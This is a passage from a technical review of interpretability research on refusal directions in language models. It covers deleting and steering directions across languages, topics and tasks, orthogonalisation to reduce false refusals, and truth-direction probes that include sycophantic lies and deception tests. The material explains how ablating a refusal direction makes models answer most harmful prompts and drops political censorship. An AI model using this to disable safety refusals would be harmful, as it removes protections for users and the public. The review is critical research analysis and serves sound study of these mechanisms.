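Some of the gap also arises because the study reports the similarity at the layer where it is highest. Matching the topics may have contributed too, by making the reasons for refusal overlap. For example, a model asked for a fictional person's phone number might refuse partly for privacy reasons.

The study also reports that each direction has a component of 0.92 to 0.95 along the line midway between the two, and treats this as a sign that they have a large part in common. These values follow from the cosine similarity, so they add no new evidence. Even two perpendicular directions would each have a component of 0.71 along that line.

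Its other results suggest that the two kinds of refusal overlap unevenly. A linear predictor trained to recognise safety refusals was 80 to 86 percent accurate on knowledge refusals, while one trained on knowledge refusals was only 58 to 63 percent accurate on safety refusals, where guessing gives 50 percent. Adding either direction generally increased refusals, strongly in Llama and less in Gemma. Adding only the part specific to one kind shifted the reasons for refusing towards uncertainty or safety, as the steering results of Joad and colleagues would suggest. The behavioural tests added directions but did not delete them, so they do not show whether either kind of refusal needs the part the two directions share.

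Another pair of refusals, those on safety grounds and those a model was instructed to give, had much less in common. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, using Llama-3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B with 50 prompts in each condition. The instructions were to refuse everything, including a question about nuclear fission and fusion. One direction was enough to control safety refusals, and directions from several methods worked about equally well. This fits the finding in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) that refusal has more than one such direction. Deleting directions built from safety prompts had little effect on the instructed refusals. Even five directions built from ordinary refusing and helpful answers did not reliably control them.

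This is evidence against a core that every refusal depends on, but the comparison is uneven. A model that refuses because of an instruction is complying with a request, so it may rely on whatever it uses to follow instructions in general. The researchers also took activations from the end of the prompt for safety refusal, but from the end of a finished answer for general refusal. The direction for general refusal may therefore represent the wording of a refusal the model has already written, and deleting that might not change the decision to refuse.

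Evidence from model components also suggests that safety refusals share common machinery. For each of five categories of harm, *C-ΔΘ* (2026) identified the 20 percent of eligible components in Llama-3.1 8B that contributed most to refusal. For any two categories, 54 to 61 percent of the components on either list were on both, compared with about 11 percent expected for random lists of the same size. Some of these components may matter for almost any output. Because all five categories concern harm, the overlap also does not show that the same components are involved when a model declines a request because it lacks information or a capability.

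## Directions conditioned on language, subject matter and task

The prompt sets that Joad and colleagues compared differed in subject, wording and source as well as in the reason for refusing. Translating prompts allows a cleaner comparison, because the requests stay the same while the language changes. A direction extracted from prompts in one language usually works in another, provided the model reliably refuses in the first. Results for subjects and tasks are less consistent, and the similarity between two directions often predicts poorly whether one can replace the other.

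### The same requests in 14 languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated Arditi and colleagues' English prompts into German, Dutch, Spanish, French, Italian, Polish, Russian, Arabic, Japanese, Korean, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. For each language, they computed directions from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts and tested deletion on another 572 harmful prompts.

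Both sets of prompts used to compute a direction are in the same language, so taking the difference in means cancels whatever the language adds to every activation.

The search for the best layer and token needed one change, because refusals open with different words in different languages and a refusal score based on English tokens would have missed most German refusals. Wang and colleagues had each model answer prompts in each language and picked out the opening tokens that were frequent and distinctive in its responses to harmful prompts. For Qwen2.5 7B, these were "I" and "As" in English and "Ich" and "Es" in German, while in Japanese and Korean they included the first characters of an apology.

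The researchers first deleted the English direction in models from the Yi, Qwen2.5, Llama-3 and Gemma-2 families, which reduced refusals in every language. They then deleted directions derived from German, Chinese and Thai in Llama-3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Whichever direction they deleted, the models then answered roughly 90 percent or more of the harmful prompts in all the languages the study calls "safety-aligned", meaning that models normally refuse such prompts in them. Directions derived from Japanese, Korean and Russian also transferred well. The term "safety-aligned" is loose, since the unmodified Llama already answered 29 percent of the harmful prompts in Korean.

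Yoruba was the exception, as directions built from Yoruba prompts transferred poorly, though somewhat better in Gemma. Before any deletion, Llama refused only 17 percent of the harmful prompts in Yoruba, Qwen 26 percent and Gemma 43 percent. Deleting the English direction did work on Yoruba prompts, lowering Gemma's refusals to 13 percent.

Wang and colleagues attribute the transfer to the directions being nearly parallel, with similarity peaking around the extraction layer. This would follow if changing the language mainly shifts every activation by the same amount. But the prompts are translations of one another, so the directions also share every difference in topic between the harmful and harmless sets. The experiment is good evidence that changing the language has little effect on a direction, but it does not test the effect of changing the subject.

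### Languages in which a model seldom refuses

The Yoruba results alone could not show whether transfer fails for languages with little training data or only for those in which the model rarely refuses. Ivanova's *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (2026) repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5 14B with Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which also have little training data. The model refused 75 percent of the harmful prompts in Belarusian, but only 12 percent in Bashkir and 8 percent in Tajik.

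When a model already answers 92 percent of the prompts, a high rate of answers after deletion means little. Ivanova therefore calculated what share of the original refusals disappeared. If $c_{\text{base}}$ and $c_{\text{post}}$ are the shares of prompts answered before and after deletion, this is

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{post}} - c_{\text{base}}}{1 - c_{\text{base}}}.$$

The published rates give these percentages, where a negative number means that refusals increased:

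| Direction from | Tested in English | Tested in Belarusian | Tested in Bashkir | Tested in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100 | 100 | 81 | 89 |
| Belarusian | 93 | 94 | 13 | 56 |
| Bashkir | 1 | 25 | −130 | −91 |
| Tajik | 30 | 63 | 6 | 0 |

A direction taken from Belarusian behaves much like one taken from English, so a shortage of training data does not by itself prevent transfer. The Tajik direction had no effect in Tajik itself, but it removed 63 percent of the refusals in Belarusian and 30 percent of those in English. Ivanova's conclusion that the Bashkir and Tajik directions do not reliably affect refusal in any of the four languages is therefore too strong for Tajik.

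Ivanova describes the directions from these two languages as too weak or noisy. A likely cause is that the procedure of Wang and colleagues discards harmful training prompts that the model is not inclined to refuse, which would leave very few in Tajik. Without that filter, the model would answer most of the prompts in the "refused" set. But noise does not explain why deleting the Bashkir direction raised refusals in Bashkir from 12 to 28 percent. The deletion may have damaged the model's output in a way that the classifier counted as refusal.

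The English direction removed 81 percent of the refusals in Bashkir, where the Bashkir direction failed. A condition-specific direction can therefore do worse than one from another condition because its own condition has too few examples of the behaviour.

Ivanova took the English and Belarusian directions from layer 30. At that layer, the Bashkir and Tajik directions were nearly perpendicular to the English one. Their similarity to the English direction peaked at other layers, around 35 to 40 for Bashkir and 20 to 25 for Tajik. This makes the Tajik direction's effect on English prompts less surprising than the similarity at layer 30 suggests. Ivanova tested one model, checked the machine translations through knowledge of related languages, and was least confident in the Bashkir translations.

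### Refusals in different domains

Researchers can translate a prompt to change its language while keeping its content fixed, but changing its subject changes the content too. In *Domain-Specificity of Refusal Representations in Large Language Models*, a FLAIRS conference paper, Tucker and Leon (2026) extracted refusal directions from distinct knowledge domains, compared them, and measured how far activations for different categories of prompt extend along each one. They conclude that the refusal direction is universal and that removing it would weaken safeguards in every domain. Such comparisons can show that domains share a representation, but testing the claim about removal requires deleting a direction extracted from one domain while the model responds to prompts from another.

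Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, likewise report that directions for refusing harmful requests do not depend on the task the user sets. But they add that deleting the global direction is a poor way to fix false refusals, because it corrects them only incidentally and disrupts the refusals that developers want.

The forum post *Experiments on refusal shape in LLMs* also compared five domains, including fraud and breaches of privacy. It used 20 harmful and 20 harmless prompts for each domain and held back five more for testing, so one changed response moves a domain's result by 20 percentage points.

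### Politically sensitive topics

Some models refuse factual questions about politics, which lets researchers study refusal without prompts about violence or crime. *Refusal Steering* (2025) gives this as a reason for studying how Chinese models respond to questions about China, and reports a steering method that removes refusals only on political topics.

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, examined the same behaviour with 24 questions about six topics, including Tibet and the 1989 Tiananmen protests. Frank paired each question with a factual control question on another subject and defined the political direction as the difference between the model's average activations on the two groups. A second set had 32 prompts on eight topics, some worded more provocatively than others, each with a Western parallel such as the Kent State shootings for Tiananmen. Because the direction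 separates political questions from questions on other subjects, rather than refusals from answers, it could easily include knowledge of the events.

Frank calls the intervention ablation, but in Qwen3-8B it went well beyond deletion. The formula was

$$x' = x - \alpha\,(\hat{r}\cdot x)\,\hat{r},$$

with $\alpha$ set to 2, 5, 8, 12 or 20. Deletion corresponds to $\alpha = 1$. At $\alpha = 2$ the component keeps its size but changes sign, and at $\alpha = 8$ it becomes seven times as large in the opposite direction. Frank tried each strength at 12 layers with three directions, making 180 combinations, and ran sweeps of six to 12 layers in the other models.

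Intervening on the political direction in Qwen3-8B eliminated refusals on the Tiananmen prompts, but few of the answers were correct. Of 96 responses, only 1 percent were accurate, and 59 percent gave the wrong event or date, in some cases describing Pearl Harbor. Frank infers that the model's political direction is entangled with factual knowledge. The intervention may also have been too strong.

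The results for GLM-4 9B, DeepSeek-R1 7B and Phi-4-mini look better, and Frank reports that their censorship disappeared and their answers became accurate. Human coding of 32 responses across these models supports a weaker claim, since accurate answers rose only from 15 to 17 and evasive ones fell only from six to four.

Frank also acknowledges that four of the eight Tiananmen prompts used to test Qwen3-8B had been used to choose the intervention's strength. A second experiment used separate prompts, two for choosing the strength and ten for testing, and there were almost no refusals after the intervention. But the unmodified model had already answered all ten test prompts, so there were no refusals to remove. The experiment therefore cannot resolve the problem, although Frank says it does.

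As controls, Frank removed directions for sentiment and formality, and a random direction, at six layers in each of five models. The controls are most informative in Qwen3-8B, which refused 17 of 72 prompts before any removal, because no control changed that number by more than two. The other four models had refused only two to six of 48 prompts. In Phi-4-mini, one sentiment control raised refusals from three to seven, which Frank describes as a single changed prompt.

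The study also compares a narrow direction with a broader one. In Qwen3-8B, a direction derived only from Tiananmen prompts cut refusals on that topic from about 100 percent to zero, while a direction derived from all eight topics cut refusals on the wider set only from 23.6 to about 18 percent. Frank plausibly suggests that mixing topics dilutes the signal for each. However, the two directions were tested on different prompts, and the narrow one had the advantage that its test prompts overlapped with those used to derive it. Testing both on the same new prompts would show whether the directions themselves differ in effect.

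Frank claims that removing a direction for safety refusals from Qwen3-8B also removes political censorship, although the safety and political directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.05. The effect was partial at best, since 35 percent of the responses were still refusals, 23 percent were evasive and none was fully accurate. The 0.05 figure was also calculated with a safety direction based on 120 pairs of prompts, while the intervention appears to have used an earlier direction based on eight pairs. That earlier direction had similarities of 0.14 to 0.45 with the political direction at some middle layers.

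Estimates of how similar two directions are can change greatly with more data. For Yi-1.5 9B, the similarity between the safety and political directions was 0.83 with eight pairs and 0.06 with 120. Frank recommends using at least 60 to 90 pairs. The estimates also depend on the choice of prompts. In GLM-4, the similarity at layer 6 was 0.93 when the political direction came from the first set of questions and 0.16 when it came from the broader set.

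### Steering towards faithful reasoning

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, but they do not always mention what influenced them. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested whether steering could make models more open about these influences. Because the experiments used steering rather than deletion, they are only indirect evidence on whether deleting a direction would transfer.

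The researchers gave three models multiple-choice questions with a hint that pointed to a wrong option, for instance by attributing that option to a Stanford professor. They took the average activation over responses whose reasoning mentioned the hint and subtracted the average over those that did not. They then added this vector at one layer while the model wrote new responses, and measured the change in how often it mentioned the hint.

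Only Gemma-3 12B responded reliably. With the professor hint, a vector built and tested on the same question set raised mentions of the hint by 26 percentage points on MMLU (general knowledge), 10 on BBH (reasoning puzzles) and 6 on GPQA (graduate-level science). Among MMLU responses that followed the hint, the share that did not mention it fell from 31 to 5 percent.

Nguyen and colleagues then applied each vector to the other collections, and did the same across four kinds of hint on GPQA. A vector's effect depended mainly on which collection or kind of hint they applied it to. Across collections, the effect correlated at 0.97 with that of the vector built for the test collection, but at only 0.22 with the applied vector's effect on the collection it was built for. For kinds of hint, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.11. The higher correlation in each pair is partly due to chance variation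 in test questions common to both measurements. When the researchers used separate halves of the questions, these higher correlations fell to 0.75 for collections and 0.41 for kinds of hint, though using halves also made each measurement noisier.

The BBH vector is the clearest example of a vector that works on another dataset without resembling that dataset's own vector. It also made Gemma mention the hint more often on MMLU, although its cosine similarity with the MMLU vector was 0.04. Vectors that the researchers found by gradient descent were also nearly perpendicular to the differences in means and worked about as well.

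The effect depends on the test and hardly at all on the vector, which could mean that all the vectors strengthen the same behaviour. It could also mean that almost any disturbance makes Gemma mention hints on MMLU. The experiments do not test this by steering with a random vector. However, the change on MMLU was consistent, as 29 percent of responses began to mention the hint and only 3 percent stopped. On GPQA the figures were 22 and 16 percent, closer to what an undirected disturbance would produce.

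Another possible explanation for the low similarity is that the vectors came from different layers. Nguyen and colleagues chose a layer separately for each setting, taking the BBH vector from layer 3 and the MMLU and GPQA vectors from layers 10 and 15. All the vectors that did not align with the others came from the first few layers. When the researchers used scripted responses to build vectors for the four hints at one shared layer, the vectors had an average similarity of 0.88 in Gemma-3 12B.

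### Why similarity and transfer come apart

A simple calculation shows why two directions can be alike without being interchangeable. Suppose a later part of the model responds to an activation only through its component along some direction $w$, that is, through $w \cdot x$. Steering and deletion change this number by

$$\alpha\,(w\cdot\hat{r}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad -(\hat{r}\cdot x)(w\cdot\hat{r})$$

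respectively. The similarity between $\hat{r}$ and a direction from another condition appears in neither expression.

Let $w = (1, 0)$ and take two directions, $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$. Their cosine similarity is −0.28, but steering with either at $\alpha = 5$ raises $w \cdot x$ by 3. The direction $(0, 1)$ has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the first, but steering with it does not change $w \cdot x$. The effect of deleting a direction $\hat{r}$ also depends on $\hat{r}\cdot x$, the amount of that direction in the test prompt's activation, so deleting the same direction can have a large effect on one set of prompts and none on another.

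The sign of the similarity matters for steering but not for deletion, because deleting $\hat{r}$ and deleting $-\hat{r}$ are the same edit, while steering with them has opposite effects. In Gemma-3 4B, the vectors for two of Nguyen and colleagues' hints had a similarity of −0.84, so deleting either one would be a similar edit, but steering with them would have nearly opposite effects. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026) compares directions from different datasets by the absolute value of their similarity. That suits deletion, but the study uses the directions to detect hallucinations, and a reversed direction would rank true and false answers the wrong way round.

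Transfer can also work better one way than the other, which a single similarity score cannot show. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* reports this imbalance between predictors of safety refusals and predictors of knowledge refusals. It was already present in early layers and persisted when the researchers reversed the order in which they trained the models on the two kinds of refusal.

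Some similarity measures predict transfer better than the cosine, but the direct test is to delete each direction under every condition, as Ivanova did with four languages. In *Two Refusals or One?*, Aaliyan applies this design to Llama-3.1 8B, deleting a direction for safety refusals and one for admitting ignorance and testing each deletion on the other behaviour. The test needs enough examples of the behaviour under every condition before deletion, and each direction should first work under the condition it was estimated from. Otherwise, a failure to transfer may only reflect a bad estimate of the direction.

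## Separating what conditions share from what is specific to one

Researchers can split one direction into a part that lies along another direction and a remainder perpendicular to it, then intervene on one part alone. This tests what the overlap between the two directions does and whether the remainder matters. In work on false refusal, deleting only the remainder corrected many false refusals and left nearly all refusals of harmful requests in place. Work on truth and on medical errors suggests that the remainder is harder to interpret than this result implies.

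### Subtracting one direction from another

Wang and colleagues developed the method in *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, their 2024 study of false refusal. Let $\hat{r}$ be the direction for refusing harmful prompts and $w$ the difference in means for harmless prompts that look harmful. The part of $w$ along $\hat{r}$ is $(\hat{r}\cdot w)\,\hat{r}$, and subtracting a share $\lambda$ of it gives

$$w' = w - \lambda\,(\hat{r}\cdot w)\,\hat{r}.$$

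At $\lambda = 1$, called full orthogonalisation, $w'$ is perpendicular to $\hat{r}$. Deleting $\hat{w}'$, the same vector scaled to length one, then leaves every activation's component along $\hat{r}$ unchanged, because

$$\hat{r}\cdot x' = \hat{r}\cdot x - (\hat{w}'\cdot x)(\hat{r}\cdot \hat{w}')$$

and the last factor is zero. Partial orthogonalisation, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, keeps some of the overlap.

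Suppose $\hat{r} = (1,0)$ and $w = (4,3)$, which have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Deleting the direction of $w$ would remove 64 percent of an activation that lies along $\hat{r}$. At $\lambda = 0.6$, $w$ becomes $(1.6, 3)$ and deleting its direction removes 22 percent. The share removed falls to 7 percent at $\lambda = 0.8$ and to zero at $\lambda = 1$. Small departures from full orthogonalisation therefore remove little of the activation, while larger ones remove disproportionately more.

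### False refusal in five chat models

Wang and colleagues used 128 prompts of each type. The harmful and harmless prompts came from Arditi and colleagues' sets, and the look-alikes came from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless prompts that even strong models often refuse. Both differences in means subtract the average for the same harmless prompts. They did the subtraction at every layer and template token, pairing each look-alike candidate with the harmful candidate from the same layer and token. They then chose the remainder whose deletion most reduced refusals of look-alikes.

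For Llama-2 7B, they report these percentages of prompts answered:

| Deleted direction | Harmful prompts | OR-Bench look-alikes | XSTest look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.3 | 14.8 | 13.6 |
| From harmful prompts | 93.0 | 100 | 93.0 |
| From look-alikes, unmodified | 46.1 | 100 | 90.0 |
| From look-alikes, fully orthogonalised | 3.1 | 65.6 | 57.6 |

Deleting the unmodified look-alike direction made the model answer nearly half the harmful prompts, so that direction did not separate the two kinds of refusal. With the orthogonalised direction deleted instead, the model answered only one more harmful prompt out of 128 than it had originally. But it still refused a third of the OR-Bench look-alikes, all of which it had answered after deletion of the unmodified direction. The overlapping part therefore also contributes to false refusals, and protecting it leaves some of them in place.

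These figures come from counting stock refusal phrases. For the main comparison of five models, Wang and colleagues used a trained classifier to judge the answers to harmful prompts. The table gives the percentage answered before and after deleting the orthogonalised direction:

| Model | Harmful prompts | OR-Bench look-alikes | XSTest look-alikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 3.2 → 2.3 | 60.9 → 74.2 | 56.1 → 57.6 |
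| Llama-3 8B | 3.1 → 6.1 | 27.3 → 47.6 | 86.4 → 93.9 |
| Llama-2 7B | 1.6 → 5.4 | 14.8 → 65.6 | 13.6 → 42.4 |
| Llama-2 13B | 1.6 → 2.3 | 5.5 → 26.7 | 24.3 → 34.8 |
| Llama-2 70B | 2.3 → 0.8 | 4.7 → 30.5 | 40.9 → 51.5 |

(The two XSTest results for Llama-2 7B, 57.6 and 42.4 percent, add up to 100, so one of them may be a refusal rate entered by mistake.)

Every model answered more look-alikes without answering many more harmful prompts. The gains were largest on OR-Bench, the source of the look-alikes used to build the direction. On OKTest, a third collection of look-alikes, results ranged from one point worse to six points better. Scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning changed by at most about a point.

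Lowering $\lambda$ made the models answer more of both kinds of prompt. When asked how to cut the heads off fish for cooking, Llama-2 7B refused at $\lambda = 1$, answered at 0.8 with a warning that this could harm the fish's health, and gave plain instructions at 0.6. However, Llama-2 13B kept refusing harmful prompts as $\lambda$ fell, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that its two directions were already well separated.

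The geometry does not fully explain why refusals of harmful prompts survived. The remainder is perpendicular to the harmful direction from the same layer and token, but the researchers deleted it at every layer, and the harmful direction may differ between layers. Changing $\lambda$ also changed which candidate was selected. In Llama-3 8B, the most effective harmful candidates were at layer 13, while the most effective look-alike candidates were mostly at layer 24 once $\lambda$ reached 0.6. Some of the selectivity may therefore come from using a later layer.

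It is also unclear what the remainder represents. Both differences in means start from the same harmless average, so the remainder runs from the line through the harmless and harmful averages to the look-alike average. It can include anything that sets OR-Bench prompts apart from that line, such as their style.

### False refusals in different tasks

Maskey and colleagues gave Llama-3.1 8B harmless tasks, such as translating a sentence or judging its sentiment, on text that contained alarming language. Within each task, they compared the requests the model refused with those it answered. In the middle layers, the activations clustered by task, and refused requests lay close to answered requests for the same task.

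They then compared two interventions. Deleting a global direction built from harmful requests reduced false refusals from 55 to 25 percent, but it also reduced refusals of harmful requests from 65 to 20 percent. A steering method from their earlier work, which adjusts the activations according to the task, eliminated false refusals and reduced refusals of harmful requests to 30 percent. This method was more selective, but it still removed more than half of the refusals developers want.

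This is weak evidence for task-specific directions, because the researchers changed both the direction and the kind of intervention. All the rates are multiples of five percent, as they would be with only 20 test prompts.

Maskey and colleagues also measured how much the tasks have in common. For each model, they found the single direction that best summarises the directions for all the tasks, and calculated the share of the set that it captures:

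| Model | False refusal | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 46.9% | 79.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3 4B | 67.3% | 73.5% |

In Llama, false refusal depends on the task much more than refusal of harmful requests does. In the other two models, the difference is only four to six points. Small samples may explain some of the difference, since random error makes directions look less alike. Even in an extended set of 3,725 prompts, Llama falsely refused only 18 translation requests and 13 sentiment analysis requests.

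The method of Wang and colleagues would also keep less of the false-refusal direction in some models. In Gemma-3 4B, the directions for false refusal and for refusing harmful requests had a cosine similarity of 0.90, so full orthogonalisation would discard 81 percent of the false-refusal direction's squared length.

### General and specific directions for truth

With more than two conditions, a direction may be common to all of them, shared by a few or specific to one. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) tested for all three kinds at once. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether language models have one direction for truth or a separate one for each subject. Ying and colleagues argue that they have both, along with directions of intermediate generality.

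They collected true and false statements of five types: definitions, empirical facts, logic, facts about fictional worlds and ethics. They added two sets with unusual kinds of lying. In the sycophancy set, the model drops its own answer to a science question and adopts the one that a self-described expert prefers. In the other set, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so the user expects false statements and a true one counts as the lie. They also included three existing tests of deception.

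The main experiments used layer 33 of Llama-3.3 70B. The directions were the weights of linear predictors, not differences in means. A predictor trained on any of the five types of statement worked well on the other four, but its AUC on the two unusual kinds of lying was only about 0.55. The predictor trained on lies that violate the user's expectations had an AUC of about 0.28 on ordinary statements, worse than guessing. True statements counted as lies in its training data, so it had learned something close to truth with the sign reversed. A predictor trained on all the domains together did well on each.

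To isolate the directions, Ying and colleagues extended iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which repeatedly fits a linear predictor and deletes the direction it used. Their version, Stratified INLP, works from the general to the specific:

1. Fit a predictor of truth on all the domains together and take its weights as the first general direction.
2. Delete that direction from every activation, fit a new predictor on what is left, and repeat. Each new general direction is perpendicular to the earlier ones.
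3. Do the same with groups of domains, to remove directions that only some of them share.
4. For each domain separately, fit a predictor to the remaining activations using only that domain's examples, then delete its direction and repeat.

The first general direction's accuracy ranged from 85 percent on logic to 100 percent on a test about concealing insider trading. Most directions from the last step were accurate in their own domain but close to chance in the others. The paper gives inconsistent counts of the directions that came out first, with 14 in the main text and 22 in an appendix.

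The order of the steps determines what counts as general. The general directions include anything that a predictor trained on all the domains can use, even if no two domains share it. Suppose truth shifts activations by $(1,0)$ for facts about geography and by $(0,1)$ for facts about fiction. A predictor with weights $(1,1)$ detects both shifts, although the two domains share no direction. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that their general directions may be combinations of specific ones. Accuracy in every domain therefore does not establish that the model has a general representation of truth.

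### Erasing one kind of truth at a time

In a second test, Ying and colleagues looked for directions that only some domains share. They used LEACE, the smallest edit that prevents linear predictors from detecting a concept, to erase truth for one of the five types of statement. They then trained new predictors on the edited activations and tested every predictor on every domain.

After one type of statement was erased, predictors for the other types remained almost perfect in their own domain, so none of those types relied on exactly the same directions as the erased one. But many of these predictors no longer worked in certain other domains, and which ones failed depended on the type erased and the type used for training. The transfer between those domains must have relied on directions that the erasure removed.

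Ying and colleagues then fitted a mathematical model in which any subset of the domains may share some directions. The fit assigned most of the shared capacity to groups of three to six domains. That estimate depends partly on the penalty they used to keep the solution simple. The penalty counts each direction once, however many domains share it, so it favours shared directions over specific ones.

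Training can also change how much two domains share. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base versions. They trained predictors for sycophantic lies on every type of statement except ethics. The AUC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but only 0.62 and 0.59 in the chat versions. Further training had apparently made the models represent sycophantic lies less like other falsehoods. In Qwen models, similarity changed in a comparable way only when the researchers penalised large weights more heavily. A split made in one version of a model may therefore not hold in another.

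### A cosine that accounts for how activations vary

Plain cosine similarity explained only part of the pattern of transfer, with an $R^2$ of 0.56 (the share of the variation in AUC that a straight line accounts for). Ying and colleagues reached 0.98 by weighting the cosine by the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

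They call this the Mahalanobis cosine similarity. The plain cosine gives every dimension equal weight, but most of the variation in these activations lies in fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions. Two predictors can therefore give almost the same results even if their weights are very different in dimensions that hardly vary.

For example, suppose the first number in an activation has a variance of 100, the second has a variance of 1, and the two are uncorrelated. The weights $(1,3)$ and $(1,-3)$ have a plain cosine similarity of −0.8. Their weighted similarity is

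$$\frac{100 - 9}{100 + 9} \approx 0.83.$$

The weighted cosine is the correlation between the two predictors' scores on the test data, because its numerator is the covariance of the scores and its denominator is the product of their standard deviations. When the predictor trained on the test domain is nearly perfect, as it was here, another predictor whose scores correlate closely with its scores will also be accurate. This makes an $R^2$ of 0.98 less surprising. It also means that the measure can be used to predict how well an old predictor will transfer only when there is already a good predictor for the new domain.

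At a given layer, the plain cosine between two directions determines how much of one is removed when the other is deleted. If the directions are perpendicular, deleting the first leaves every component along the second unchanged, even when the two components are strongly correlated across prompts and the weighted cosine is high. The weighted cosine is useful for predicting what a linear predictor can recover.

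### Steering with general and specific truth directions

Ying and colleagues also tested whether their directions affect a model's answers. They steered Llama-3.1 8B at layer 15 on 1,024 factual questions, each paired with a correct answer and a wrong one of the same kind, such as another person's name. They measured how much steering changed the log ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's.

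Fourteen domain-specific directions improved this measure by an average of 0.05, which means the ratio of the two probabilities rose by about 5 percent. The general direction reduced the measure by 0.07, lowering the ratio by about 7 percent. The effects were largest when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer and negligible when it favoured the wrong one, so steering changed the model's confidence but corrected few mistakes. The directions that helped mainly made the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, especially the wrong one.

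The result may depend more on how well a direction matches the test than on how general it is, so it does not show that specific directions are better as a rule. Most of the specific directions came from factual statements, which match the test, whereas the general direction also drew on sycophantic lies. The direction specific to sycophancy did more harm than the general one. The effects are also small enough that they need to be compared with those of random directions, and the experiment did not involve deletion.

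### Shared directions for medical mistakes

Directions that seem to describe different kinds of error can be nearly the same. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied wrong answers that Llama-3.1 8B gave to medical exam questions and sorted them into three kinds. An error counted as "overthinking" if the model got the same question right in at least six of ten attempts. The other two kinds were factual errors and faulty reasoning from correct facts, and human and AI annotators often disagreed about which of these two an answer showed.

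For each kind of mistake, Liu subtracted the average activation for wrong answers from the average for correct ones. The average of the three resulting vectors served as the shared direction. If $v_m$ is the vector for one kind and $\bar{v}$ the average, the part specific to that kind is

$$\text{specificity}_m = \frac{\lVert v_m - \mathrm{proj}_{\bar{v}}\, v_m\rVert^2}{\lVert v_m\rVert^2}.$$

The average specificity was 0.119, so about 88 percent of each vector's squared length was shared. This follows from the vectors' average cosine similarity of 0.82, by the same arithmetic as for the average of several refusal directions. Perpendicular vectors would still share 33 percent. If the averages for the correct answers and for each kind of mistake were all equally far apart, the share would be 67 percent. In Qwen2.5 7B, the average similarity was 0.34 and the share was only 59 percent.

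Liu first tested the three directions on a classifier that identified the kind of mistake from the activations with 51.4 percent accuracy, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. Removing the directions lowered accuracy to 25.8 percent on the responses used to compute them. When Liu computed the directions from one half of the responses and tested on the other half, removing them changed accuracy by only 0.2 points. The large effect came from overfitting, and the classifier could identify the kinds of mistake just as well without these directions.

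Deleting the overthinking direction at layer 16 did affect the model's own answers. On 1,273 new questions, it corrected 131 answers and made 177 correct ones incorrect, lowering accuracy by 3.6 points. On a subset of 300 questions, deleting a random direction raised accuracy by an average of 0.3 points across ten directions. The abstract calls the edit LEACE, but a footnote explains that it was plain deletion. Liu infers that the overthinking direction overlaps with processing the model needs to answer correctly, or is part of that processing. Either is plausible, since the direction separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

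Steering with the vector for the detected kind of mistake changed accuracy by −0.2 points, but steering with the shared direction reduced it by 12.1 points. This gap is puzzling because, at 88 percent shared, the two would typically have a cosine similarity of 0.94. It probably has more to do with where, when and how strongly Liu applied the vectors than with their directions. Each specific vector also still contained the shared part, whereas the specific directions of Ying and colleagues are perpendicular to the general ones. The null result therefore does not contradict the small improvement Ying and colleagues found.

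The refusal direction had a specificity of 0.999, which means only that it is nearly perpendicular to the shared direction for medical mistakes. Almost any random direction would score as high. Although steering with the refusal direction worked, its score is therefore weak evidence for Liu's suggestion that high specificity predicts successful steering.

### What the remainder means

Full orthogonalisation makes two directions perpendicular but does not make their effects independent, as Wollschläger and colleagues have also argued. Later layers can combine the two components before the model produces its output.

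A single mechanism could produce the whole pattern that Wang and colleagues found in Llama-2 7B. Suppose a model refuses whenever the sum of two numbers in its activation exceeds 5. The average activation is $(0,0)$ for ordinary requests, $(6,0)$ for harmful ones and $(3,3)$ for harmless look-alikes, so the model refuses both of the last two. The harmful direction is $(1,0)$, and the remainder of the look-alike direction is $(0,1)$. The deletions have these effects:

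| Deleted direction | Harmful request | Harmless look-alike |
|---|---|---|
| None | (6, 0): refused | (3, 3): refused |
| Harmful, (1, 0) | (0, 0): answered | (0, 3): answered |
| Look-alike, unmodified | (3, −3): answered | (0, 0): answered |
| Look-alike, remainder (0, 1) | (6, 0): refused | (3, 0): answered |

Deleting the remainder corrects only the false refusals, even though the model has no separate mechanism for them, because look-alikes need the second number to exceed the threshold and harmful requests exceed it without that number. If real models work this way, deleting the remainder should also make them answer harmful requests that they had refused only narrowly, such as one at $(4,2)$. Full orthogonalisation leaves the component along the harmful direction unchanged, but a refusal that also depended on the remainder would still be lost.

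Subtraction also assigns everything two directions share to the one being subtracted. Wang and colleagues subtracted the harmful direction from the look-alike one. The reverse order would leave the look-alike direction whole and give a remainder for harmful prompts. Neither order is better on geometric grounds, and they chose theirs to preserve refusals of harmful requests.

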